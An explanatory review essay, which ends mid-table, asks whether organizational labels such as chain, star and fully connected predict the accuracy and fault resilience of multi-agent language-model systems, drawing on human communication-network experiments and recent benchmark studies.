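# Whether organizational categories predict the robustness and performance of multi-agent language-model systems

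## What the structure labels mean and what it is for one to predict

In a multi-agent language-model system, several instances of a large language model work on one task and send each other messages. Each instance is an agent, with its own instructions and its own context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. Developers build these systems for work such as software engineering, web navigation and office tasks, and usually classify them by which agents exchange messages, using names like chain, star, tree, fully connected, hierarchical and flat. Many people expect these categories to predict how a system will behave, for example that a hierarchy will catch its members' mistakes or that a chain will pass them along. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the names refer to and what counts as a prediction.

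### Five graphs on four agents

Suppose four agents have to find out whether lower urban speed limits reduced road deaths. A developer might give them different jobs, so that one plans, another searches, a third checks the figures and the fourth writes. Or all four might get the same instructions and each write a full answer. *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of channels between agents, calls a team with different jobs heterogeneous and a team of replicas homogeneous. The choice matters because it affects whether an agent can check incoming messages for itself. An agent that has searched the same sources as its neighbor may notice a wrong figure, while one that only writes up the messages it receives has little to check them against.

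In a communication graph, each node is an agent, and an edge runs from agent A to agent B if B receives A's messages. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common rule for running a system on such a graph. In every round, each agent writes a new response based on the original task and the messages its neighbors sent in the previous round.

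| Label | Channels | What each agent sees besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | Nothing from the others |
| Chain | A→B→C→D | B sees A's work, C sees B's, D sees C's; A sees nothing |
| Star | A↔B, A↔C, A↔D | A sees everyone; B, C and D see only A |
| Tree | A↔B, A↔C, B↔D | A sees B and C; B sees A and D; C sees only A; D sees only B |
| Fully connected | all six pairs, both ways | Everyone sees everyone |

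The chain, star and tree each need three channels here, and the fully connected graph needs six. With *n* agents, the sparse graphs need *n* − 1 channels and the fully connected graph needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten agents need either 9 or 45. Chains and stars are also trees in the mathematical sense, so the word "tree" can be ambiguous. In all three sparse graphs, there is at most one route between any two agents. If the channel between B and D fails in the tree, D is cut off from the other agents. If it fails in the fully connected graph, D can still get B's finding through A or C. This second route is called a redundant path.

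The sparse graphs differ in how many times agents rewrite a finding as they pass it along. In the chain, B and C each put A's finding in their own words before it reaches D. In the star, B's finding passes through at most one other agent before it reaches its recipient.

### One name, several graphs

The vocabulary comes from management science and distributed computing. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) took "linear", "flat" and "hierarchical" from management science. Researchers applied organizational names to software agents long before language models. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) described nine forms, including hierarchies, teams and markets. The picture of nodes that exchange messages with their neighbors in rounds comes from distributed computing. *AgentsNet*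 (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, also borrows its problems from that field, such as electing a leader or reaching consensus. Management terms mostly describe who has authority, while graph terms describe who can communicate with whom. These can differ within one system, as in a committee whose members all hear one another but that still has a chair.

Even "chain" has no fixed meaning. In the *Corrupting Ties* experiment (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a chain reads only its immediate predecessor. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent reads all earlier answers. *COOP$^2$* (2026), in which agents gather resources together in a grid world, likewise has each speaker broadcast to everyone who follows. With four agents, the first kind of chain has three edges and the second has six, so in the second the last agent reads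 the first agent's finding directly. Evidence that chains garble information would apply mainly to the first kind.

Two studies measure how faults affect "hierarchical" and "flat" systems, but they use these labels for different graphs. Huang and colleagues formally define a hierarchical system as a rooted tree, in which every agent except the root has exactly one incoming edge. Their shorthand, A→(B↔C), does not fit this definition, since B and C each receive messages from A and from one another. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "hierarchical" for a supervisor that delegates to a worker and gets the worker's evidence back. Their "flat" workflow is a sequence of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent, with one extra branch that carries the worker's evidence straight to the end. For Huang and colleagues, "flat" means that every agent exchanges messages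 with every other.

Researchers also classify the same system differently. Yang and colleagues classify CAMEL, in which a "user" agent refines the output of an "assistant" agent, as a star. Huang and colleagues classify it as flat, and the survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) classifies it as hierarchical. CAMEL has only two agents, so a two-way link between them is a star, a tree and a fully connected graph at the same time. Yang and colleagues call AutoGen a tree, while Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a star in *ST-EVO*. AutoGen is a toolkit for building systems, and Zhou and colleagues built all three of their workflows in it. However, all three papers that classify MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with five agents, call it a chain or "linear" system.

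The broader terms cover an even wider range of structures. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) classes star and tree as centralized, and chain and mesh as decentralized. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), every agent in a decentralized system sends to every other. A result about decentralized systems may therefore concern a chain, which is as sparse as a connected graph can be, or a fully connected graph, which is the densest. The meaning of "mesh" varies as well. In Chataigner and colleagues' version, each of five agents hears only three of the others.

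### What the graph leaves open

Even if everyone agreed on which graph each label refers to, a label would not define a system. Chataigner and colleagues write a system as a triple (*G*, *S*, *f*), where *G* is the communication graph, *S* is the activation schedule, which lists the agents that act in each round, and *f* is the aggregation rule, which turns their outputs into one final answer. For the speed-limit question, a chain could have the schedule ({A}, {B}, {C}, {D}) and use D's answer as the result. A fully connected system could activate all four agents in each of three rounds and then take a majority vote.

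The star shows how much the schedule can matter. With four agents, Chataigner and colleagues' version runs ({A}, {B, C, D}, {A}), so the center answers first, the others read that answer and give their own, and the center then decides. The "hub-spoke" version in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* runs ({B, C, D}, {A}), so the outer agents answer before reading anything. If A starts with a mistaken belief about speed limits, the three-step schedule passes it to the other agents before they answer, while the two-step schedule never passes it to them. The graphs also differ, because A sends no messages to the others in the two-step version, but papers use the same family of names for both. "Centralized" in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) also means one-way traffic, from three specialists to a summarizer, whereas the orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' centralized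 system can run several rounds with its sub-agents.

Structures with different labels often also differ in how they combine agents' answers. Chataigner and colleagues take a majority vote in their fully connected and mesh networks but let a designated agent decide in the star and the chain. One altered answer may not change a vote among five agents, but it can change the decision if it comes from the designated agent. Chataigner and colleagues find that planted biased answers do more damage in chains than in densely connected networks. This would be hard to interpret from final decisions alone, but they also track individual agents' decisions. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* avoids the problem by applying the same plurality vote to every structure. This isolates the effect of the graph better but is less realistic, because the first agent in its chain answers before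 reading any others, yet has the same vote as the last agent, which has read them all.

Even agents that never communicate need a rule for combining their outputs. Kim and colleagues join the outputs of their independent agents without comparing them, so if one of four answers is wrong, it stays in the result. A vote would remove it if the other three were right. Kim and colleagues distinguish the graph from what they call the orchestration policy, which also covers whether a central agent may overrule the others, whether memory lasts from round to round, and when the system stops.

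The triple has no separate symbol for what the messages contain, so their content must be stated as well. Agent B might tell C only that deaths fell by a fifth, or it might add the source, the years and the cities. The edge is the same in both cases, but C can check the claim only if it gets the details. Zhou and colleagues tested something similar by removing required evidence from messages while leaving them readable. In many of the runs that then failed, there was no sign of a problem at the time.

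The declared graph does not always describe what happens during a run. It shows which messages are possible, as *MESA* points out, but routing during the run determines which of them reach the final output. Some systems use a shared message pool or workspace instead of private channels. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a classification by Guo and colleagues that treats the pool as a separate structure, alongside layered, centralized and decentralized ones. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) explains that agents' connections match what they can see only under direct messaging, and that a star whose agents all read a common workspace may expose everything to every agent. Wu and colleagues propose a system in which a scheduler can redraw the graph for each round of dialogue, in which case no single label applies.

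### The outcomes

Task accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right. Where no single right answer exists, as with research proposals, Zhu and colleagues have a language model score the result against a rubric, which is less objective. Either score means little without a single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent with the same tools on the same tasks. The two must also be matched on compute, because four agents may beat one simply by using four times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues therefore gave each team member fewer steps than the lone agent.

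The effect of adding agents is the change in accuracy as the team grows and the label stays the same. Under some labels, adding agents also changes how much each agent reads. In a fully connected team, an agent reads three messages a round if the team has four agents and nine if it has ten. In a chain where each agent reads only its predecessor, an agent reads one message however long the chain is.

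Resilience is how little task success falls when someone introduces a fault, compared with the same system without it. Huang and colleagues report the absolute drop, the score without the fault minus the score with it. Zhou and colleagues pair each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and settings, and compute the loss among cases that succeed without the fault:

$$L = \frac{\text{faulted runs that fail although the clean run succeeds}}{\text{faulted runs whose clean run succeeds}}$$

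Absolute drop and conditional loss can rank systems differently. In an invented example, two systems each attempt 100 tasks. System X solves 80 without the fault and 60 with it, because it loses 22 of its successes and happens to solve 2 tasks it had failed before. System Y solves 40 without the fault and 25 with it, losing 15 and gaining none. Y is more resilient by absolute drop (15 points against 20), but X is more resilient by conditional loss (22/80, or 27.5%, against 15/40, or 37.5%). Absolute drop favors weak systems because they have fewer successes to lose.

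Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor, whose task-level form is a team's error rate divided by a single agent's. Computing this ratio does not involve introducing faults, so it is another measure of accuracy and does not directly measure resilience.

### Three strengths of claim

Saying that a label predicts one of these outcomes can mean three things of increasing strength, and the evidence has to be tested against each. The weakest is that results differ between labels within one experiment. Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchical systems lost the least performance when one agent turned faulty is, as it stands, a claim of this sort, and so is Yang and colleagues' observation that task performance varies by up to 10% between structures. Such results show that the groups differed, but leave open whether the graph caused the difference and whether it would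 happen again.

A stronger claim is that the ranking of labels holds when the task or the model changes. Parks and Alharthi (2026) object in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* that existing evaluations show which structure does well only after the fact, and only for the task measured. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, which held the agents and voting rule constant, the chain came last of five structures on trivia questions and on school arithmetic, but tied for first on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Some of that difference may be luck, since the five arithmetic scores spanned only 1.3 percentage points, or four runs in 300.

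The most demanding claim, and the most useful to a developer, is that the label improves forecasts for cases nobody has yet run. Testing this claim requires held-out data. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 260 combinations of language model, benchmark and structure, hiding a fifth of them at a time and predicting the hidden ones from the rest. The label should improve on a forecast that already uses the language model's capability and the task's difficulty, because those alone predict a good deal. If researchers hide combinations at random, others from the same benchmark remain in the fit, so the test is easier than forecasting results for an entirely new kind of task.

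A structure label can help forecast results even if the ranking of structures changes from task to task. For example, if chains reliably outperformed other structures on tasks with a fixed order of steps and reliably did worse on the rest, anyone who knew the task could still use the label to choose a structure. A stable ranking can also add little to a forecast if the differences between structures are small compared with the differences between models.

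## Experiments on networks of people

Psychologists studied this question in groups of people decades before anyone could study it in software. In the late 1940s, Alex Bavelas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a way to control who could write to whom in a small group, so that an experimenter could change the network while keeping the task the same. Harold Leavitt, a doctoral student there, ran the experiment that most later work copied. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) compared four networks of five people, and an article followed in 1951.

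### Five people and a common symbol

Each group of five sat around a circular table with partitions between them and passed written cards through slots, which the experimenter could open or block. Each person had a list of five symbols out of a possible six. Each list was missing a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five. A trial ended when each person had thrown a switch for the symbol they believed was common to all the lists. Leavitt used 100 undergraduates in 20 groups, five groups to a network, and gave each group 15 trials.

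His "wheel" is a star. His chain is a line of five people who could pass messages in both directions, so information usually moved from the two ends to the person in the middle. But chains of language-model agents usually pass messages in only one direction. The "Y" is a small tree in which the central person has three neighbors, one of whom is also connected to the fifth person. In the circle, everyone has two neighbors and nobody is central.

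Leavitt first worked out the fewest messages and the least time that perfectly efficient people would need. One person needs at least *n* − 1 messages to collect everyone else's information, and sending the answer to the others takes at least *n* − 1 more. The minimum is therefore 2(*n* − 1) messages, or eight for five people, whatever the network. The minimum time does depend on the network. If neighbors swap cards simultaneously, the circle can finish in three steps, while some of the other networks need five. By this reasoning, the circle should have been the fastest.

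| Mean per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors still uncorrected when the trial ended | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Enjoyment of own job, 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The circle groups were slow and sent many messages, though their members liked their jobs best. All five wheel groups used the minimum of eight messages at least once. The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks in the table. Times on the last trial ranged from 28 to 220 seconds among the chain groups alone, and Leavitt thought he had not really tested the networks for speed. The difference in speed was statistically significant only for the fastest single trial.

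One of the five groups in the wheel, a star-shaped network, made 34 of that network's 49 errors. Its central member mistook incoming information for finished answers and sent it out as answers, and the others had no way of checking. Circle groups made more errors but corrected 61% of them before the trial ended, compared with 37% in the chain. Leavitt tentatively suggested that people with two sources compare them, while people with one source come to see themselves as subordinates and accept whatever arrives. This is an early argument for redundant paths, but it rests on five groups per network and on accidental mistakes rather than deliberately introduced faults.

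Leavitt explained the ranking by centrality, which for each person is the sum of all distances in the network divided by the sum of that person's distances to the others. He then added up how far each member fell short of the most central one, which gives 0 for the circle, 7.4 for the chain, 9.8 for the Y and 13.6 for the wheel. The rows for messages and enjoyment follow this order exactly. The other rows depart from it slightly, because the chain's fastest trials were a little slower than the circle's and the wheel groups made more errors than the Y groups. A fully connected group also scores 0, so Leavitt expected it to behave like a circle. In later experiments that ranked the two differently, the fully connected groups were always faster.

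### Learning to organize

In a five-person star, four people can write only to the fifth, so the network already determines who collects the information, whereas members of a circle have to work that out. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (Guetzkow and Simon, 1955) examined how the network affects both the way a group organizes and how well it then works. The results appear in a later review of the field in *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks* (Shane, 1976). Stars were fastest overall, followed by fully connected groups and then circles. The network made it easier or harder to get organized, but among groups that had settled on a stable way of working, speed did not differ significantly between networks.

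The psychologist Marvin Shaw objected that this was only a correlation, since better groups might both organize sooner and work faster. Another experimenter, Schein, found that groups became efficient before they became organized, which is evidence against organization being the cause.

Longer experiments nonetheless point the same way as Guetzkow and Simon's. Burgess (1968) kept four-person stars and circles going for 800 problems, with rewards and penalties. By Shane's account the stars leveled off after 200 to 300 problems and the circles after 500 to 600, at similar speeds. Most earlier experiments had stopped by the 60th. Shane then simulated four-member circles and fully connected groups that learned from past successes, and these too ended up needing similar numbers of messages, with the fully connected groups getting there sooner. (He called the circle a one-level hierarchy and the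 fully connected network a two-level one, so loose labeling is not a habit of computer scientists only.)

A group's history also matters. According to *Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962), groups working in identical networks, with the same label and the same procedure, differed in efficiency depending on which network they had worked in before.

### The reversal on complex tasks

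Leavitt's symbol problem needs almost no thought once the information is in one place. Other experimenters used problems that take some working out. In one, each member knows some of the facts about a company's move, and the group has to find how many trucks the company needs. It is moving 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters, and a truck holds 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters, so the answer is seven.

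Shaw's 1964 review of 36 experiments found that centralized groups did better on simple symbol problems and decentralized groups did better on complex ones, such as arithmetic and discussion problems, according to *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023). Shaw attributed this to what he called saturation. The person at the center of a star network has to read and answer everyone's messages as well as do the arithmetic, and past some point cannot keep up. In the symbol task, that person only has to compare five short lists.

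The reversal is not consistent across the experiments from which people derived it. Shane reproduces a table by Burgess that sorts the results of 1951 to 1964 by task. On simple tasks, the star came first in seven of thirteen results and the fully connected network in three, with no significant difference in the other three. On complex tasks, counting two conditions of one experiment separately, the fully connected network came first or shared first place in six of ten results and the star came first in one, with no difference in the other three. Choosing the star for simple tasks and the fully connected network for complex ones would therefore be right in 13 of 23 results. Always choosing the star would be right in eight, and always choosing the fully connected network in nine, so knowing the task helps. However, Shaw wrote or co-wrote four of the six complex-task results that favor the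 fully connected network. The table also ranks groups by how fast they solved problems, so it is little help in judging whether a careful but slow group would have been more accurate.

The psychologists Collins and Raven reviewed the same literature in 1969 and thought it "almost impossible to make a simple generalization about any variable" without some study contradicting it.

Reagans and colleagues reused the original design with a harder version of the task. They gave 77 five-person teams up to 15 trials of finding a common symbol, but the symbols were tangrams, abstract figures with no agreed names. Three of the six can all pass for a rabbit, so a team has to invent a vocabulary before it can solve anything. The fully connected teams were the least accurate, although under Shaw's rule they should have done best. The best teams had two central people, linked to each other and to all three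 of the others, and stars came second. The network with two central people has seven of the ten possible channels and fits none of the usual labels.

The researchers used the similarity in wording between consecutive messages as a sign of shared language. Shared language developed most slowly in star networks, but a given rise in similarity there was associated with an estimated gain in accuracy about five times as large as in fully connected teams. They suggest that a fully connected team settles quickly on the first name someone proposes (such as "bunny"), even if it is ambiguous, while the outer members of a star keep trying different names and the center picks a good one.

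The study by Reagans and colleagues randomly assigned teams to networks and measured their accuracy, so it deserves more weight than most of the older results. One weakness is that 32 teams never finished the 15 trials. The effect is also modest. The reported correlations imply that fully connected teams had about 0.4 fewer correct members per trial, out of five, than the other teams. Being fully connected accounts by itself for less than 1% of the trial-to-trial variance in accuracy, while the logarithm of the number of trials a team had already done accounts for about 10%.

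### Searching for solutions on larger networks

In a second line of research, each person had the whole problem, could try solutions alone, and learned through the network how well other people's attempts had scored. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated 100 such problem-solvers in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. A solution was a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five of the others. This creates many solutions that are far from the best but that no single change can improve. In each round, a solver copied its best neighbor if that neighbor was doing better, and otherwise tried changing one of its own choices.

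The fully connected network improved fastest and then stalled, because every solver had copied the same decent solution. The simulated line, in which each solver could see only its neighbors, improved slowly but ended higher. The line had no such advantage on problems with a single peak. Researchers in this tradition call a network efficient if information spreads through it quickly. In their terms, inefficient networks did better on complex problems in the long run.

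Shaw's review found dense communication better for complex tasks, and Lazer and Friedman found it worse, but "complex" covers two different kinds of task here. In the truck problem, nobody can find the answer without the others' facts, so a missing message is a loss. In the simulation, everyone can search alone, and the danger is that they all stop looking too soon. A team of agents with different jobs and sources is closer to the truck problem, while several copies of one agent answering the same question are closer to the simulation.

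Equally sparse networks can differ greatly in the average distance between their members. A star and a line of *n* members both have *n* − 1 channels, but the average distance between two members is 2(*n* − 1)/*n* steps in the star and (*n* + 1)/3 in the line. With 100 members, that is 1.98 steps in the star and about 34 in the line. A result about networks that spread information slowly therefore applies to the line and does not support stars.

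In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for the best place to drill for oil over 15 rounds. Each person could see the choices and earnings of exactly three others, so the networks had the same number of channels and differed only in how those channels were arranged. Unlike the simulated solvers, people did better in efficient networks, even though Mason and Watts had designed the problem to favor inefficient ones. They traced this result to individual decisions about when to copy and when to explore, which varied with the network.

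*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) addresses the contradiction in earlier findings. According to a Santa Fe Institute news item on the paper, some studies had found that people collaborated best when everyone could talk to everyone, and others when each person worked closely with a few neighbors. Barkoczi and Galesic again simulated groups of 100 but varied the rule by which individuals learned. When individuals copied the best performer they could see, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, inefficient networks did better. When they copied the most common solution among their contacts, efficient networks did better. A majority takes time to form among a person's contacts, so copying it slows the group's convergence on a single solution, and an efficient network then does less harm. The same network could therefore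 do better or worse than another on the same problem depending on the learning rule, which labels for network structure do not include.

This reconciliation is itself a simulation, and it shows only that a difference in copying rules would be enough to produce the conflict. Mason and Watts's participants followed messier rules than either of the two in the simulation.

### Who sits at the center

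Experiments on numerical estimates show another limit of organizational labels. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Each person answered, saw the average answer of their neighbors, and could revise twice. Thirteen groups had a decentralized network, where each person had four neighbors, and 13 had a centralized network with one highly connected person. In the other eight groups, members had no contact with each other.

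The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralized groups. In the centralized groups, it moved toward the central person's opinion, which made it more likely to end up further from the truth.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 60, 80, 90, 110 and 140, averaging 96. They are connected in a star, with one person at the center. The outer four each move halfway to the center's original guess, and the center moves halfway to the average of the other four original guesses. The group's average becomes 112.5 if the person who guessed 140 is at the center, and 101.25 if the person who guessed 110 is. The error therefore grows from 4 to 12.5 in the first case and shrinks to 1.25 in the second. In a fully connected group where everyone moves halfway to the others' average, the group's average would stay at 96.

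Becker and colleagues found that people in the real decentralized groups revised their first guesses less when those guesses were more accurate. The better guesses therefore gained weight as the discussion went on, which would explain why the groups improved.

### Would agents behave like these groups?

Some of the results of these experiments depend on human nature and some on arithmetic. Overload at the center is partly arithmetic, because the central member of a ten-member star reads nine reports a round whether it is a person or a language model. A model can read far more before it starts to lose track, however, so it may become overloaded at a quite different point. The dependence on the task also seems likely to carry over to language models, at least in the broad sense that pooling scattered facts and searching for a good idea make different demands on a network.

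Leavitt thought that low morale at the edge of the wheel might eventually make a group less efficient, but there is no particular reason to expect boredom to do the same to a group of agents. If circles were slow mainly because their members took hundreds of problems to settle who does what, a developer can remove much of that handicap by writing the division of labor into each agent's instructions. But an agent that keeps no memory between tasks never gets the practice that let Burgess's circles catch up.

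Shared training is probably the largest difference between these groups of people and groups of language-model agents. Becker's groups started from varied guesses, and the accurate people held on to theirs. Five instances of one model may start from much the same mistake, in which case it hardly matters which one is at the center. An agent that happens to be right may also be no more stubborn than the others.

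Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave language models a task from the human network experiments. In the original, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had people play a naming game, in which two players see the same picture and earn a reward if they give it the same name. Groups settled on a single name when anyone could meet anyone, but when people met only their neighbors, different names took hold in different parts of the network. The language-model version had 24 to 200 agents, who chose from a fixed pool of names and remembered only their own recent rounds. The agents also converged on one name. They developed a strong collective preference for certain names even where single agents had none, so testing agents one at a time did not reveal the group's bias. Because the experimenters paired the agents at random throughout,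 they reproduced the human result for one network but did not test whether changing the network would change the outcome for agents as it did for people.

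## Task accuracy when only the graph is changed

A researcher can give the same language-model agents the same question under different graphs, whereas in the human experiments, groups in different networks also contained different people. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 do this or come close to it. They cover question answering, coordination puzzles, research proposals and two grid-world games, and the graph matters far more in some of these tasks than in others.

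### Questions that one agent could answer alone

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* provides the cleanest comparison. Its agents come from a pool of 20, made by pairing four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompting styles, such as asking for a plan first. The agents answer the same questions under five structures, and the final answer is always the most common one.

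As described earlier, each agent in the chain reads all earlier answers, and only the center of the star reads other agents' answers. In the fully connected structure, every agent answers, reads all the other answers and answers again. The tree has 15 agents. The eight at the bottom answer alone, and each agent higher up reads the answers of the two below it.

| Percent correct | Independent | Chain | Star | Tree | Fully connected |
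|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 83.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 20.0 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 41.5 | 46.3 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 72.5 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| All 1,479 runs | 62.4 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 65.0 |

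The accuracy gap between the best and worst structures ranges from 1.3 points on arithmetic to 5.8 on hard reasoning. Differences between benchmarks and between models are much larger. The easiest and hardest benchmarks are at least 71 points apart under every structure. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* ran two of the four models alone on the same arithmetic test, where Phi-4 scored 93.3% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.6%. That 28-point gap is about 20 times the gap between structures on arithmetic.

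Each benchmark contributes about 100 questions, each run three times. The star differs from the independent structure only in that the center agent's vote is open to influence, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much luck affects the scores. They differ by up to 1.4 points. The gaps on trivia and arithmetic are no bigger than that, so they are weak evidence of any ranking. The gaps of 4.0 to 5.8 points on the other three benchmarks look more like real effects.

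Voting improved accuracy more than communication did. With all 20 agents, the average single agent scored 54.7%, a vote among independent agents scored 64.3%, and the best structure for each benchmark scored 66.4%. Voting therefore added 9.6 points and communication added at most another 2.1, even though the best structure was chosen after the results were known.

Discussion and majority voting correct many of the same errors. On arithmetic, discussion in the fully connected structure made the average agent 5.9 points more accurate, but the panel's score stayed at 94.7%. The majority would have outvoted most of the agents that discussion corrected.

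Communication also turns right answers into wrong ones, but probably less often than the paper claims. On the misconceptions benchmark, 32% of the agents that were right when working independently were wrong in the chain, which the paper attributes to communication. In the star, the figure was 23% even though almost none of the agents had read anything, so most of those agents had just given a different answer the second time.

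### Puzzles that need agreement

The graph matters much more in the coordination experiments of *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, whose test suite is called MAFBench. They use five tasks from AgentsNet:

- Consensus: all agents have to settle on the same value.
- Leader election: exactly one agent has to end up as leader.
- Coloring: each agent picks a group that differs from its neighbors' groups.
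- Matching: agents pair up with a neighbor who also chooses them.
- Vertex cover: the agents choose as few coordinators as possible so that every channel has one at an end.

One model ran all the agents, in teams of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100, and each agent could send messages only to its direct neighbors. The researchers compared six kinds of graph: line, hierarchy, fully connected, small-world, scale-free and Delaunay. Small-world graphs have mostly local channels plus a few long shortcuts. Scale-free graphs have a few agents with very many channels. Delaunay graphs join points on a plane to nearby points in a mesh of triangles. The researchers ran each combination only once.

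Only the fully connected graph reached consensus consistently, and it took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents it used about 2.6 million tokens, while the sparser graphs used between 5.7 and 18.3 million and failed. Consensus is scored as success or failure, so the gap between structures is as large as the measure allows. (A small-world graph of four agents also succeeded. The number of rounds it received implies that all four agents were directly connected, so it was a fully connected graph under another name.)

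Dense graphs did not have the same advantage on the other tasks. With 100 agents, coloring scores ranged from 81% on the Delaunay graph to 98% on the small-world graph and the hierarchy. Vertex cover scores ranged from 72% in the hierarchy to 85% on the scale-free graph. In matching with 50 agents, the hierarchy scored 80%, the scale-free graph 68% and the fully connected graph 24%. An agent with 49 possible partners presumably finds it harder to pick one who also picks it, and the fully connected team had only three rounds. The Delaunay graph scored zero on matching with 100 agents, but the token count and running time listed for that run are identical to those of its consensus run, so the entry may be a copying error.

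These three tasks do not isolate the effect of the graph as well as consensus does. In AgentsNet, the communication graph also determines which agents must pick different groups or may pair up, so changing the channels changes the problem. Consensus and leader election have the same goal on every graph.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* recommends fully connected or nearly complete graphs for tasks that need agreement across the whole system, such as leader election. But in its own runs, the fully connected graph and the hierarchy elected a leader only in very small teams. Small-world and scale-free graphs failed at every team size. The Delaunay graph succeeded in medium and large teams but used many tokens.

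### Research proposals and grid worlds

Zhu and colleagues compared a star, a tree, a chain and a fully connected team at writing research proposals. Each agent received the research profile of one author of a real machine-learning paper, and together the agents proposed a new idea on the paper's topic. The scores covered innovation, safety and feasibility. The fully connected team did best, and the star scored about the same. The tree scored lowest on the task and used a lot of tokens.

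Zhu and colleagues show the scores in a chart without listing them, so readers can rank the structures but can't measure the gaps between them. For comparison, five models in fully connected teams scored between 70.2% and 84.1% on these proposals, a gap of 13.9 points, though four of the five were within about four points of each other. The researchers compared the structures only on this task, although their benchmark has five others. They had also built the task around a team in which everyone collaborates with everyone, which may have helped the fully connected structure.

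The largest differences on any graded score come from *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), which had teams of three or six agents gather resources in a grid-world game called MA-Crafter. Wood is worth 1 point, stone 10, coal and iron 25 each, and a diamond 80. Coal requires two agents collecting at once, and iron and diamonds require three. The researchers compared agents who could not communicate, a star with a leader, and a chain whose members speak in turn. They ran each combination five times and reported the mean score and standard deviation.

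| Team | Independent | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-5.4 | 809 ± 406 | 267 ± 174 | 182 ± 85 |
| 3 GPT-5.4-mini | 147 ± 142 | 39 ± 24 | 29 ± 6 |
| 3 Llama-4-Scout | 30 ± 8 | 24 ± 7 | 18 ± 6 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 | 691 ± 304 | 230 ± 167 | 35 ± 15 |
| 6 GPT-5.4-mini | 87 ± 35 | 142 ± 89 | 27 ± 6 |
| 6 Llama-4-Scout | 33 ± 8 | 51 ± 7 | 20 ± 12 |

In these tests, the choice of structure affected scores nearly as much as the choice of model. The best structure scored 1.7 to 20 times as much as the worst, depending on the team, and the best model scored 1.7 to 27 times as much as the worst, depending on the structure and team size.

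The chain scored lowest in all six teams. Agents without communication scored highest in four teams, even though the valuable resources require several agents to act together. The star scored highest in the other two, which were the six-agent teams of the two weaker models. Its lead is clear for Llama-4-Scout but could be due to chance for GPT-5.4-mini, whose scores varied a lot between runs.

Much of the effect comes from the time limit on each run, which includes the time agents spend reasoning and communicating. The game moves forward only when every agent has a plan. Six GPT-5.4 agents completed 68 steps on average without communication and 21 in the chain. In score per step, the chain was the best structure for Llama-4-Scout at both team sizes. It was still the worst for GPT-5.4, but this measure puts short runs at a disadvantage because agents have to make tools before they can collect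 anything valuable. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues add that later agents in the chain tended to follow earlier ones, so the team was slow to move on to better resources.

The ranking did not hold in their other game, CUBE, in which agents push blocks to one side of a grid and heavy blocks need several agents. The scores were whole numbers from 0 to 6, with no spread reported. Six GPT-5.4 agents scored 6 in the star structure and 1 in each of the other two. Six GPT-5.4-mini agents scored 0 in the star and 3 in each of the other two. Three GPT-5.4 agents scored 1 in every structure.

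### Which label wins where

| Task | Best | Worst | Gap between structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Fully connected, star | Chain | 1.4 points |
| Common misconceptions | Fully connected | Tree | 4.0 points |
| Expert knowledge | Fully connected | Tree, independent | 5.4 points |
| School arithmetic | Star | Chain | 1.3 points |
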